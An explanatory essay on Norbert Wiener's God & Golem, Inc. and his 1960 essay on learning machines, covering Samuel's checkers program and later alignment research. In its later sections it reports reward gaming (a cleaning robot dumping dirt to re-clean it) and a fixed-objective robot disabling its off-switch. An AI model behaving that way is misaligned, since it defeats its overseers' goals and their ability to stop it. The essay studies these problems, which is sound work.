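# Norbert Wiener's God &amp; Golem, Inc. as an early argument about learning machines

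## Wiener's book, the 1960 essay and their main terms

*God & Golem, Inc.* (MIT Press, 1964) is a short book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines that learn, machines that copy themselves, and how machines and people share work. He had already made the argument about learning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 essay in *Science*. Both texts bear on what researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

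Wiener (1894–1964) entered Tufts College at eleven and had a Harvard doctorate at nineteen, according to JTA's obituary, *Dr. Wiener, World Famous Scientist, Dies at 69; Was Father of Automation*. He then studied with Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy at Cambridge and with David Hilbert at Göttingen, according to The Times' obituary, *Men, Machines and Mathematics*. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1919 and stayed for four decades. During the Second World War he worked on anti-aircraft fire. A gunner has to aim at where the aeroplane will be, so Wiener developed mathematics for predicting the rest of a flight from the part already flown. He had therefore helped to automate part of warfare before he warned about automated war in both texts. After the war he openly refused any more military work. The historian Steve Heims, introducing a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human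 Use of Human Beings* (1950), writes that most of his scientific colleagues then considered him an eccentric in everything but mathematics.

### Steering, feedback and learning

Wiener named his field in *Cybernetics* (1948). In a passage quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 88* (2011), he applies the name to "the entire field of control and communication theory", in animals as well as machines, and derives it from the Greek for steersman. He grouped control with communication because, as he explains in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, one has to send a message to control anything, and the control works only if messages come back to show that the order has arrived and taken effect.

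A ship's steersman uses feedback. When the compass shows that the bow has swung left, he turns the rudder to bring it right and checks again. He doesn't need to know whether wind or current pushed the ship, or calculate beforehand how it will respond to the rudder. A blindfolded man following a timetable of rudder movements would need to know both. Wiener describes feedback as control "on the basis of its actual performance rather than its expected performance". His own example is a driver, who can use the same habits in a light Austin and a heavy truck because he corrects each swerve as it happens. Feedback can fail when the corrections are too strong. A steersman who answers every deviation with too much rudder will swing the ship past its heading, first to one side and then to the other, and Wiener describes guns that oscillate more and more widely when the correcting push is too hard.

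The steersman learns only when he uses many past voyages to change his way of steering, for example by giving less rudder in a following sea because that has kept the ship straighter. Wiener treats learning as feedback of a higher order, in which experience adjusts "whole policies of behavior" as well as single movements. In the 1964 book he defines a learning system as one that converts incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and alters that rule in a way that tends to improve its performance on a test, which he calls the criterion of merit. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or understanding, so Wiener can apply it to a computer without first settling whether computers think. It is also broad enough for him to count natural selection as a kind of learning, with the species as the learner.

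An automatic pilot that learned to steer would need a criterion of merit too. If its makers chose the average deviation from the set course, the machine would get better at holding the course. It would also burn extra fuel, wear out the rudder gear and make the passengers sick, unless the criterion included fuel use, wear and passenger comfort.

Wiener wants the criterion of good performance to be "clear-cut, objective", and he takes games as his model. Chess players may disagree about how to win, but anyone who knows the rules can tell whether White has won. His counterexample is the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling themselves and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Nobody could learn to win that match, because winning has no meaning in it. Much of what people care about lies somewhere between the two games, and Wiener concedes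 that finding a sharp test of good performance "raises many problems".

### From the 1949 draft to the book

In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, invited Wiener to write about what the coming machine age would be like. Markel disliked the draft and asked for another. Wiener wrote one, and in August an editor asked him to send the first draft again so that the paper could combine the two. By then Wiener was in Mexico and the draft was in his office at MIT, and he gave the thing up. The newspaper printed neither version. Markoff (2013), in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, told the story in the same newspaper after an independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, came across the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012. (The archive's online typescript of *The Machine Age* (1949) bears the label "version 3", so there may have been more rewriting than that.)

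Most of the excerpts that Markoff printed concern computing machines, factories and the value of a worker's labour. Toward the end, Wiener turns to folk tales and sets out much of his later argument. He writes that machines will do what people ask of them, not what people ought to have asked, and illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants wishes with horrible consequences. He has a separate worry about machines that learn, because any independence people allow them is a possible "defiance of our wishes". He compares them to a genie that will not willingly go back into the bottle.

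He used the same two stories in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his popular version of *Cybernetics*. The book appeared in 1950 and, much reorganised, in 1954; Heims finds the revision tidier but misses the bluntness of the original. Wiener cited the 1950 edition when he returned to the tales in 1961, so they were not added in the revision. In the 1954 text, he matches each story to a kind of machine. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal-minded", like the paw. One that can learn resembles the genie, and will "in no way be obliged" to decide as its owners would have decided. Some pages earlier, he says that a learning machine for chess may turn without notice into a machine for doing something else if its builders have not fixed the rules of chess in it. He also warns there against throwing one's responsibility onto a machine, whether or not it can learn.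 He had no actual machine to point to, and wrote that the time was "not yet ripe" for designing a chess player that learned.

By 1959 Wiener had an example of a learning machine, a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. On 27 December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* printed an adapted text on 6 May 1960. He argued that a machine can "transcend some of the limitations" of its designers, and may be both effective and dangerous for that reason. He was opposing the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, so people can always step in and change its course.

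His argument applies even to machines that are no cleverer than people. Wiener grants that people may in principle be able to understand, eventually, any machine they can build. But a fast machine may finish its task, and do any resulting damage, well before anyone has worked out what it was doing. Having the power to stop it is not enough either. To explain why, Wiener returns to feedback and borrows a case from medicine. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, someone in charge of a machine too fast to follow can switch it off but cannot tell when to do so.

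In 1961 Wiener added a chapter on learning and self-reproducing machines to the second edition of *Cybernetics*. In it he retells the tales of magic and drops the distinction he had drawn in 1954, writing that "the new and real agencies of the learning machine are also literal-minded." The *Science* essay had already tended toward this view, and the 1964 book keeps it. In 1954 he thought the learning machine was dangerous because it might not do what its owners wanted. He now thought it was dangerous because it would do exactly what they told it to do, by means they did not foresee. The later view fits his definition better, since a system that learns in his sense changes its methods and keeps its criterion. But his earlier worry, that learning might change the task itself, was not obviously a mistake, and the definition does not answer it.

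The book grew out of lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris, though Wiener says he completely rewrote the material. He dated the preface 30 August 1963. He died in Stockholm on 18 March 1964, two months after President Johnson awarded him the National Medal of Science. In 1965 the book won the National Book Award in Science, Philosophy and Religion (The Marginalian, 2019).

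### The plan of the book and its religious cases

The text runs to 95 pages, and the publisher's blurb, reproduced on Monoskop's *God and Golem, Inc* page, recommends it to "the intellectually alert public". Its eight chapters are numbered but untitled. After an opening chapter on method, Wiener names three points at which cybernetics touches religion. Chapter II covers the first, machines that learn. Chapters III and IV cover machines that reproduce, which he connects to religion because scripture has God make man in his own image and Wiener thinks a machine can do something comparable. The mathematics there is heavy enough that he invites readers to skip it. Chapters V and VI turn to ethical questions about machines and people working together. Chapter VII digresses to caution economists and sociologists against applying exact formulas to vague quantities. Chapter VIII is a single paragraph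 explaining the title.

Wiener takes no position on whether God exists, and he begins his discussion of religion by setting aside absolutes such as omnipotence and omniscience. He considers whether an omnipotent God can make a stone too heavy for Him to lift, a question to which either answer seems to limit God's power. He compares the puzzle to dividing infinity by infinity, which gives no definite result until one specifies how each infinity came about. He concludes that "omnipotence" and "omniscience" are loose, reverent ways of asserting very great power and very great knowledge. Without these absolutes, knowledge, power and worship remain as facts about the world that both believers and nonbelievers can study.

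He then turns to the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. He reads both as describing a game in which the Devil plays against God for human souls. In orthodox Jewish and Christian teaching, God created the Devil. The game would be pointless if God were all-powerful, but a God with limited power might lose to something he made. An engineer can test whether a limited creator can play a real game with his own creature. That question doesn't depend on belief in the Devil, and Wiener uses checkers to answer it.

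So this part of the argument takes no premise from theology. Wiener admits that he is forcing religious situations into a cybernetic frame, and likens his method to the anatomist's knife, which explores "only by doing violence". By chapter V, however, he has started to take moral vocabulary from religion. He calls it sorcery, or simony (the buying and selling of church offices and their powers), when people use automation for private profit or nuclear war, although he insists that the judgement holds "whether we believe or not in God".

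### The golem, and what the evidence is for

*God & Golem, Inc.* mentions the golem in only two places. In the best-known form of the legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of sixteenth-century Prague shapes a man out of clay and brings him to life with holy words, to serve and protect the city's Jews. In some tellings the creature runs wild and the rabbi has to turn it back into clay. Wiener never uses this ending, though it would have suited him well. He first mentions the golem in chapter V, in a remark about patronage. Two hundred years ago, he says, a scholar who claimed to make machines that learn or multiply would have faced the Inquisition unless he could win over some great patron, as Loew won over the Emperor Rudolf. The golem does not appear again until the last paragraph, where Wiener calls the machine its "modern counterpart". He makes his point about literal commands with other stories, chiefly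 "The Monkey's Paw" and Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice".

Wiener concludes from working machines, especially Samuel's checkers program, that a machine that learns can act in ways its maker did not foresee and may be too slow to correct. He uses old stories of magic to argue that such a machine will pursue what people asked for rather than what they meant. He also argues from human practice that automation tempts people to disown their decisions. His examples include the people he calls gadget worshipers, who prefer machines to people because machines obey and can be blamed.

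## Evidence from machines: the checkers program, self-copying circuits and Samuel's reply

Wiener's best evidence that a machine can surpass its maker was Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (draughts in Britain). Samuel, an electrical engineer, wrote it in his spare time and showed it on television in February 1956. No computer could play the game by working out every line to the end. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. Like people, a program therefore has to judge positions without seeing how the game will end, and it can learn by improving its judgement.

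### How a checkers program learns

As Wiener describes it, the machine first lists the legal moves. It scores each one on a few features, such as how many squares the player would command, how freely the pieces could move and how many pieces each side would have. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results to get a figure of merit, and plays the move with the highest figure. From time to time it stops playing and reviews its record of past games to find weights that would have given higher figures to positions that occurred mostly in won games, and lower figures to positions that occurred mostly in lost ones. Then it resumes play with the new weights.

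Wiener mentions 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weightings for command, mobility and pieces. Suppose move A scores 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 0 for pieces, while move B scores 1, 3 and 1.

| Weights | Move A (2, 1, 0) | Move B (1, 3, 1) | Machine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:3:2 | 20 + 3 + 0 = 23 | 10 + 9 + 2 = 21 | A |
| 9:4:4 | 18 + 4 + 0 = 22 | 9 + 12 + 4 = 25 | B |

Both rows have the same position, rules and features. Only the weights have changed, so an opponent who expected A now faces B.

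Wiener compares playing against a machine to playing chess by post, where a player sees only the opponent's written moves but can still tell whether the opponent is hasty or careful. In this sense, a machine with fixed weights has a rigid personality. A trick that beats it once will always beat it, but may stop working against a machine that learns. The learning machine also "absorbs part of its playing personality from its opponent", because it learns from games against people.

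### What Samuel built, and how well it played

Samuel's program, which ran on an IBM 704, was more elaborate than this sketch. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, and up to twenty when captures were pending, and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backward to the current position, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Wiener contrasts game-playing machines with the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games, in which each player assumes the best possible reply. He overstates the difference for the program he was citing, which used a shortened version of von Neumann's method.

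The program also learned during a game, without waiting for the result. After each move it compared the score it had earlier given a position with the score it now got by looking ahead. Samuel wanted the first score to match the second. If the later score was higher, the program had undervalued the position, so features that had counted in the position's favour should have had more weight and those that had counted against it less. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the balance of pieces, with 16 in use at a time and 22 in reserve. When a feature repeatedly showed the weakest connection with the differences between the two scores, the program replaced it with the next one in reserve.

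The program trained by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during play, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha got too many black marks for losing, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor way of playing.

Samuel set the purpose of the game himself, rather than letting the program learn it, by fixing the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He pointed out that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and learning could only make it better at that. He also saw that his learning rule alone could reward a useless way of scoring positions. A program that only had to make its quick scores agree with its later ones could count the squares on the board. Because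 that number never changes, the scores would always agree and the program would learn nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by requiring the score to include the difference in pieces.

In the first series of 28 training games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at one time or another. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program now counted against a position what it had earlier counted in its favour, or vice versa. Amateurs who played the program during what amounted to the third week of games found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". It still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who programmed it.

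Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours in the 1960 essay. In the book, he writes that after a day or so of working in, the machine beat Samuel "rather consistently" for a considerable period. He adds that Samuel was no checkers expert and could win again after a little more instruction and practice. Burck's 1964 *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that the program "now consistently beats him", so it is unclear who was ahead by then.

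Against strong players the program did much worse than its reputation suggested. Wiener contributed to that reputation. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quotes him as saying in another text that checkers programs already played better than a master up to the end game. The best-known evidence for such claims was a single win in 1962 over Robert Nealey, whom IBM advertised as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a very different account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966. Schaeffer's own program, Chinook, rated the 1962 game a draw until Nealey made a basic mistake. Samuel's program later gave up its winning position, but Nealey failed to notice. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and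 in 1966 the two contenders for the world title beat the program in all eight games. In their obituary of Samuel, *Arthur Samuel*, McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990) still described Nealey as the reigning state champion and fourth in the nation. Samuel was more careful. In his second report on the program, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he described it as "still unable to outplay checker masters".

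### The creator's game with its creature

Wiener's conclusion requires only a machine that surpassed its designer at a task, not a master player, and both men agree that Samuel's program surpassed him. The program also gives Wiener an answer to the question he took from the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, whether a creator can play a real game with his creature. Samuel made the program, lost to it, and had to practise before he could win again, so the outcome of their games was open.

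The answer applies only to creators with limited knowledge. An omniscient God, Wiener says, would know the complete theory of checkers, and would find it as empty a contest as ticktacktoe. (In 2007 Schaeffer's group proved by computer that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so this particular knowledge no longer requires omniscience.)

Wiener also argues that if Samuel had foreseen all the machine's new habits, he would have had no difficulty beating it. That doesn't follow, because someone can know exactly what rules a program uses and still lose if he can't apply them fast enough. Samuel gave Burck the same explanation for his own defeats. He said the machine won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. The program also played a fairly interesting game before it had learned anything.

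Samuel's training records are better evidence that he did not foresee what the program would do. He had not expected weak opponents to mislead it, but their bad moves led it to make the wrong corrections, and he had to change the procedure. In the early experiments he also neglected to recompute a score after the weights changed, which made the program swing back and forth. Samuel compared this fault to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback loop. The steersman who gives too much rudder has a similar problem, but in Samuel's program the learning itself was overcorrecting.

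### A circuit that copies itself

Machines could learn as a species does, by natural selection, only if they reproduced with small differences that later copies inherited. Wiener had no working example of such reproduction comparable to Samuel's program for learning. He offers an existence proof, describing one method by which a machine could copy itself. He does not claim that it is the only method or that living things use it.

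Wiener means a copy that is an operative image, which does what the original does whether or not it looks like the original. He illustrates the difference with Pygmalion's statue, which only looked like a woman until the gods brought it to life.

The electrical device to be copied is a "black box", meaning that nobody can examine its inside. Copying it requires knowing how it would respond to any signal. Steady oscillations are enough to test a linear circuit, in which the response to two signals together is the sum of the responses to each. For other circuits, Wiener uses random noise, which comes from the irregular flow of electrons in a current. Given enough time, noise has some chance of imitating any signal to any required accuracy, so the device's response to noise carries information about its response to every other signal.

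The same noise goes into a set of "white boxes", standard units whose construction is known. Their outputs, added in the right proportions, can approximate the output of any machine of this kind. Wiener chooses the units so that, under noise, the square of each unit's output averages 1 and the product of two different units' outputs averages 0. One can then measure how much of each unit the black box contains.

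Suppose that the black box behaves like 3 times unit U minus 2 times unit V, although nobody knows this. Multiplying its output by U's output at each moment gives

(3U − 2V) × U = 3U² − 2UV.

Over time U² averages 1 and UV averages 0, so the product averages 3. Multiplying by V's output instead gives 3UV − 2V², which averages −2. Multiplying by any other unit's output gives an average of 0. Each average is therefore the amount of that unit needed to reproduce the box, which is 3 of U, −2 of V and none of the others. Strictly, the averages should be taken over all possible noise signals, but Wiener cites a theorem that for this kind of noise an average over time gives the same result with probability 1.

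The apparatus can turn each average directly into the setting of a potentiometer, without anyone writing the numbers down. The potentiometer is an adjustable resistor that controls how much one unit contributes to a blank assembly of white boxes. Once set, the assembly does what the black box does. It can also serve as the original for the next copy, which will match it in structure as well as in behaviour. If a setting that should be 3 comes out as 3.1, the next copy starts from 3.1, so variations can pass from copy to copy. Natural selection could act on these variations, although Wiener doesn't describe any machines competing to survive.

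The proof assumes a supply of blank, adjustable assemblies, along with the noise generators, multipliers and averaging devices to set them, so the machine makes its copy by configuring parts that someone else has already built. Wiener compares the blank assemblies to the nutrients from which a gene forms another gene, but his circuit makes none of the machinery that does its copying, whereas a cell makes most of it. The proof also assumes that the original runs stably and can be described well enough with a manageable number of units.

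Philosophers and biochemists told Wiener that any likeness between his self-copying circuit and living reproduction was superficial. He replied that rejecting an analogy without proof is as dangerous as asserting one without evidence. The principle is fair, but it led him to suggest that some form of radiation might carry messages between genes and their surroundings. Biologists have since explained gene copying by chemical bonding and enzymes. The circuit gives his argument more lasting support by showing that people can reproduce what a machine does without opening it or understanding how it works inside.

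### Samuel's refutation

Samuel rejected Wiener's interpretation of the checkers program in a reply that *Science* published as a refutation on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's essay. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of the reply. Samuel writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the sentence more fully and shows that it named Wiener.

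Samuel then argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those its programmer specified or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. In his view, anyone who denies this must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

He also told Burck in 1964 that he expected programs to change their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But he argued that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how, and that instructing a machine to be intelligent seemed to require more understanding than the intelligence it was to imitate. People would therefore remain in control. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently. He thought the chance of building one was about the same as every American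 having a coronary on the same night.

*God & Golem, Inc.* cites Samuel's 1959 paper but not his reply, though it answers the same objection. Wiener grants that in one sense the designer has built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He says this need not mean that the designer has "explicitly foreseen" all of its new habits.

This distinction answers most of Samuel's argument. A program and its inputs may determine every move it will make, yet its author may have no idea what those moves will be. This requires no magic and holds whether or not people have free will. When a program learns, its author is also not the only person who influences it, because its weights are shaped by the games it plays and by its opponents.

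Samuel has the stronger argument about purposes, and his give-away checkers example illustrates it well. The program would pursue whichever goal he gave it and could not learn to adopt the other one. By the time of the book, though, Wiener's argument no longer depended on a machine with a will of its own, since he thought a machine could do harm by following its instructions. Samuel's reply is weakest in its phrase about subsidiary intentions, because an aim can follow from a programmer's rules and still be one that the programmer would never have endorsed. Counting the squares on the board would have been such an aim, and Samuel prevented it only because he happened to think of it in advance.

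### What followed

A geometry proof from 1956 shows how much a few rules can produce. That summer Marvin Minsky, later a leading artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, proposed some simple rules by which a program might prove theorems. Before anyone had written the program, people tried the rules by hand on the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. School textbooks usually prove this by drawing an extra line down the middle of the triangle, but the rules led to a proof that compares triangle ABC with its own reverse, ACB. Side AB equals AC, the angle at A is common to both, and AC equals AB, so the two triangles match and the angles at B and C are equal. According to Papert, the result surprised everyone there. The proof was not entirely new, but Minsky had not knowingly put it into the rules.

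Samuel's program also kept surprising him. In an unfinished paper, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1980) admitted that his later version had not lived up to his hopes. Players well below master level had found its weaknesses and could steer it into positions that it played very badly. He now called its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had merit. This counts against both Wiener's high opinion of the program and Samuel's confidence that a programmer knows what he has put into it.

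Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. Commenting on an earlier, more hopeful paper by Wiener, he wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". This was a reasonable judgment of the computers of 1981, but they were hardly a test of his fears, because few of them learned and even fewer acted on anything important faster than people could check. In the same comment, Samuel faulted Wiener for thinking in 1952 that some tasks were impossible for computers when they were only difficult.

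In 1960 Wiener reported that friends working on chess machines expected master play in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction himself. Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, earned the US title of master in 1983, just inside that limit. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, was less accurate. He predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Burck reports that he still stood by this in 1964. IBM's Deep Blue did not defeat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

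The chess players Wiener consulted for the book also expected people to lose interest in chess once machines had mastered it, but people have not. Wiener thought a little more work on the end game might bring the checkers program near master level, which was far too hopeful. The belief that Samuel had already solved checkers harmed research. According to the University of Alberta, when Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had refused to fund his work on checkers, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

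Samuel's position faced a harder test from a method he had set aside, training a network of randomly connected switches by reward and punishment. In 1959 he distinguished this method from his own, in which the programmer designs a system to learn one specific thing. He thought training networks might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off. His checkers program had to choose its features from a list he had written, because he could not find a satisfactory way for it to invent its own.

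In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without such a list. Its programmers gave a neural network the rules and a procedure for learning from games against itself, with no human games to study, and it became stronger than the best conventional chess program of the time. They had shown it how to learn, as Samuel said someone must, but they had not needed to understand chess better than it did. They also could not see how it judged a position by reading a table of weights, as Samuel could with his program. They still specified the goal in full, which is easy in chess because the rules define exactly what counts as a win.

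## Evidence from stories: machines that grant the request and not the intention

Wiener used fiction to show what happens when people state a goal badly. He could not use Samuel's checkers program for this, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at checkers.

### The paw, the broom and the genie

In "The Monkey's Paw", a sergeant-major back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The husband wishes for £200. Soon a man arrives from the factory where their son works and tells them the son has died in an accident there. The company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear a knocking in the night, and use the last wish to send his ghost away. In Wiener's reading, the father never said that the money should not come through his son's death, a condition any human listener would have taken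 for granted.

Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" adds a process that the person who started it cannot stop. A boy who has to fill a water butt remembers enough of his master's magic to set a broom to work, but not the words to halt it, and he is close to drowning when the sorcerer returns. The broom does what the boy intended, in the way he intended, but keeps going after the job is done. In the 1960 essay, Wiener remarks that even a written spell might not have saved the boy, since he could have drowned while looking it up.

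Wiener puts a tale from the *Arabian Nights* beside these two, and in 1960 he lists it among the stories in which magic is literal-minded. In the tale, a fisherman opens a jar and frees a genie who, after ages of imprisonment, has sworn to kill whoever lets him out. The tale doesn't belong on that list, because the fisherman makes no wish that the genie could misread. The genie threatens him out of malice, and he escapes by flattering it into climbing back into the jar. A machine like this genie would have an aim of its own, which was closer to Wiener's worry in 1954 than to his later one.

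### The argument without the magic

Wiener's argument about literal commands needs four premises:

1. A machine pursues only the criterion of merit that people give it.
2. That criterion leaves out some of the things those people care about.
3. The machine finds ways of meeting the criterion that nobody foresaw.
4. People cannot understand what it is doing, or step in, soon enough to prevent the damage.

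If all four claims are true, people should expect harm even from a machine that works perfectly. Samuel's program is evidence that machines find unforeseen strategies. Wiener's definition of learning nearly implies that they pursue only their criterion. The stories have to support the other two claims, that people leave things out and that these omissions are dangerous.

A story can show that granting a request is different from satisfying the person who made it, as Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" does very clearly. It can't show how often a granted request fails to satisfy. Jacobs chose how the £200 would arrive, and a legacy from an aunt would have fulfilled the same wish but made a less interesting story. The paw is also designed to teach a lesson, since in Wiener's own retelling a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate. Wiener trusts such legends as "the accumulated common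 sense of humanity", but storytellers have always had a reason to prefer wishes that go wrong. The argument applies to machines only if the harmful way of meeting a criterion is among the easy or high-scoring ways, and only experience with machines and institutions can settle whether it is.

Some of that experience comes from offices and governments. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites Goodhart's law, the social scientists' rule that the more people use an indicator as a target, the less reliably it measures what they wanted from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a case from a standard AI textbook, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This scores higher than keeping the floor clean, so the unwanted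 strategy requires neither bad luck nor a malicious enchanter.

### Two time scales

A wrong goal does little harm if somebody notices the mistake and can reverse it. Wiener writes that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with their expectations, so that "the feedback goes through us" and they can turn back. He says he would hate to ride in the first car with automatic photoelectric steering unless it had a handle he could use to take over if the car headed for a tree.

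Wiener's example of delayed feedback is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose the factory makes 40,000 bottles a day that nobody will buy, at 10 cents each. That ties up $4,000 a day, or $720,000 after 180 days. With the same machine and the same faulty goal, the owner would find out after $28,000 if someone counted the stock every week.

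If the factory ran a hundred times faster, the owner would lose $2.8 million before a weekly count, and would have to count about every 100 minutes to hold the loss to $28,000. This is why Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to develop "pari passu", or in step, with the machines' performance. He blamed much of the danger on the difference between human and machine time scales, which leaves a fast machine's operators like the patient with ataxia. Wiener thought that being unable to feel where one's limbs are could be as great a deprivation as paralysis. The owner of the bottle factory had a working switch for all six months, but didn't know there was a reason to use it.

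The factory is an odd example of speed, because anyone could have walked into the warehouse and seen the bottles. It shows that a slow machine can also do great damage if nobody checks on it. Wiener says the trouble arises whichever partner is faster. In his other case, the scientist is the faster partner in a process where 50 years are like a day, and he can't wait to see whether his work will serve the ends he cares about.

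### The sentence about purpose

The essay's best-known sentence comes from this discussion. Wiener argues that some machines act in a way "so fast and irrevocable" that the data for intervening come too late, so people cannot efficiently interfere once they have started them. Before starting such a machine, people need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they "really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it".

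Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to make this a founding text of alignment research. He co-wrote a paper with Hadfield-Menell and two others that opens with the sentence and calls it one of the earliest explanations of the problem. The paper keeps the words about being unable to interfere but cuts the clause about speed and irrevocability. Russell's slides for a talk, *AI*, put the same shortened version beside King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold. By the time of a talk excerpted in Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine*, Russell had reduced the sentence to an unconditional rule that the purpose has to be the one people desire, "otherwise we're toast."

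The short form also appears in Gabriel and Ghazavi's *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) and in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), among others. Both print "interfere effectively", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do, where *Science* has "efficiently interfere", which suggests that papers have copied the quotation from one another. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) and *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) quote the full sentence. None of this proves that alignment researchers got the idea from Wiener. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their mathematics on work about inferring goals from behaviour and relate it to the economics of employers and employees, and they trace neither to him.

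Russell gives a reason other than speed for thinking that people will be unable to intervene. In his slides he argues that a robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has an incentive to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. People might know exactly what such a robot was doing and find that the switch no longer worked. In Wiener's comparison, this would be paralysis, whereas Wiener had worried about ataxia.

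### Russell's remedy

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, jokes that the third wish is always to undo the first two. He concludes that people should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those are, and it learns about them from what people do. A request is then one piece of evidence among others about what people want. Russell told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, that a good robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his wish to cover his food, his drink and his relatives.

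Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a human who knows what she wants and a robot that doesn't, with both scored by her preferences. In one of their examples, she can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that knew nothing of her tastes would take this for a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can infer that she values them almost equally, and it makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a robot that takes her behaviour at face value can go wrong, much as the monkey's paw does by taking words at face value, and she does better by acting in a way that teaches the robot what she wants.

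*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, applies the idea to a robot's off-switch. Suppose a robot gives its plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot tells her the plan and lets her decide whether to switch it off, she will stop the plan only if it is bad, so waiting is worth 8 on average. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by waiting.

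This routes the feedback through people again, as Wiener wanted, but it works only if they can judge the plan. If the plan is too fast or too obscure for the owner to judge better than a coin toss would, waiting is worth 2, and the robot does better to go ahead without her. The clause that Russell cut from Wiener's sentence therefore describes a limit of his remedy. Russell admits to several others. People's actions are poor evidence of their preferences, so a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude that he wanted to lose. People also want incompatible things, and a machine might find it easier to change their preferences than to satisfy them.

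### Would an intelligent machine know what people meant?

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses Wiener's wish stories and calls the scenario "self-refuting". He says it assumes that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. It also assumes that the machine could work out how to rewire brains yet misunderstand a simple instruction. Pinker counts interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and balancing conflicting goals as parts of intelligence, so he argues that a machine without these abilities would be too stupid to be dangerous.

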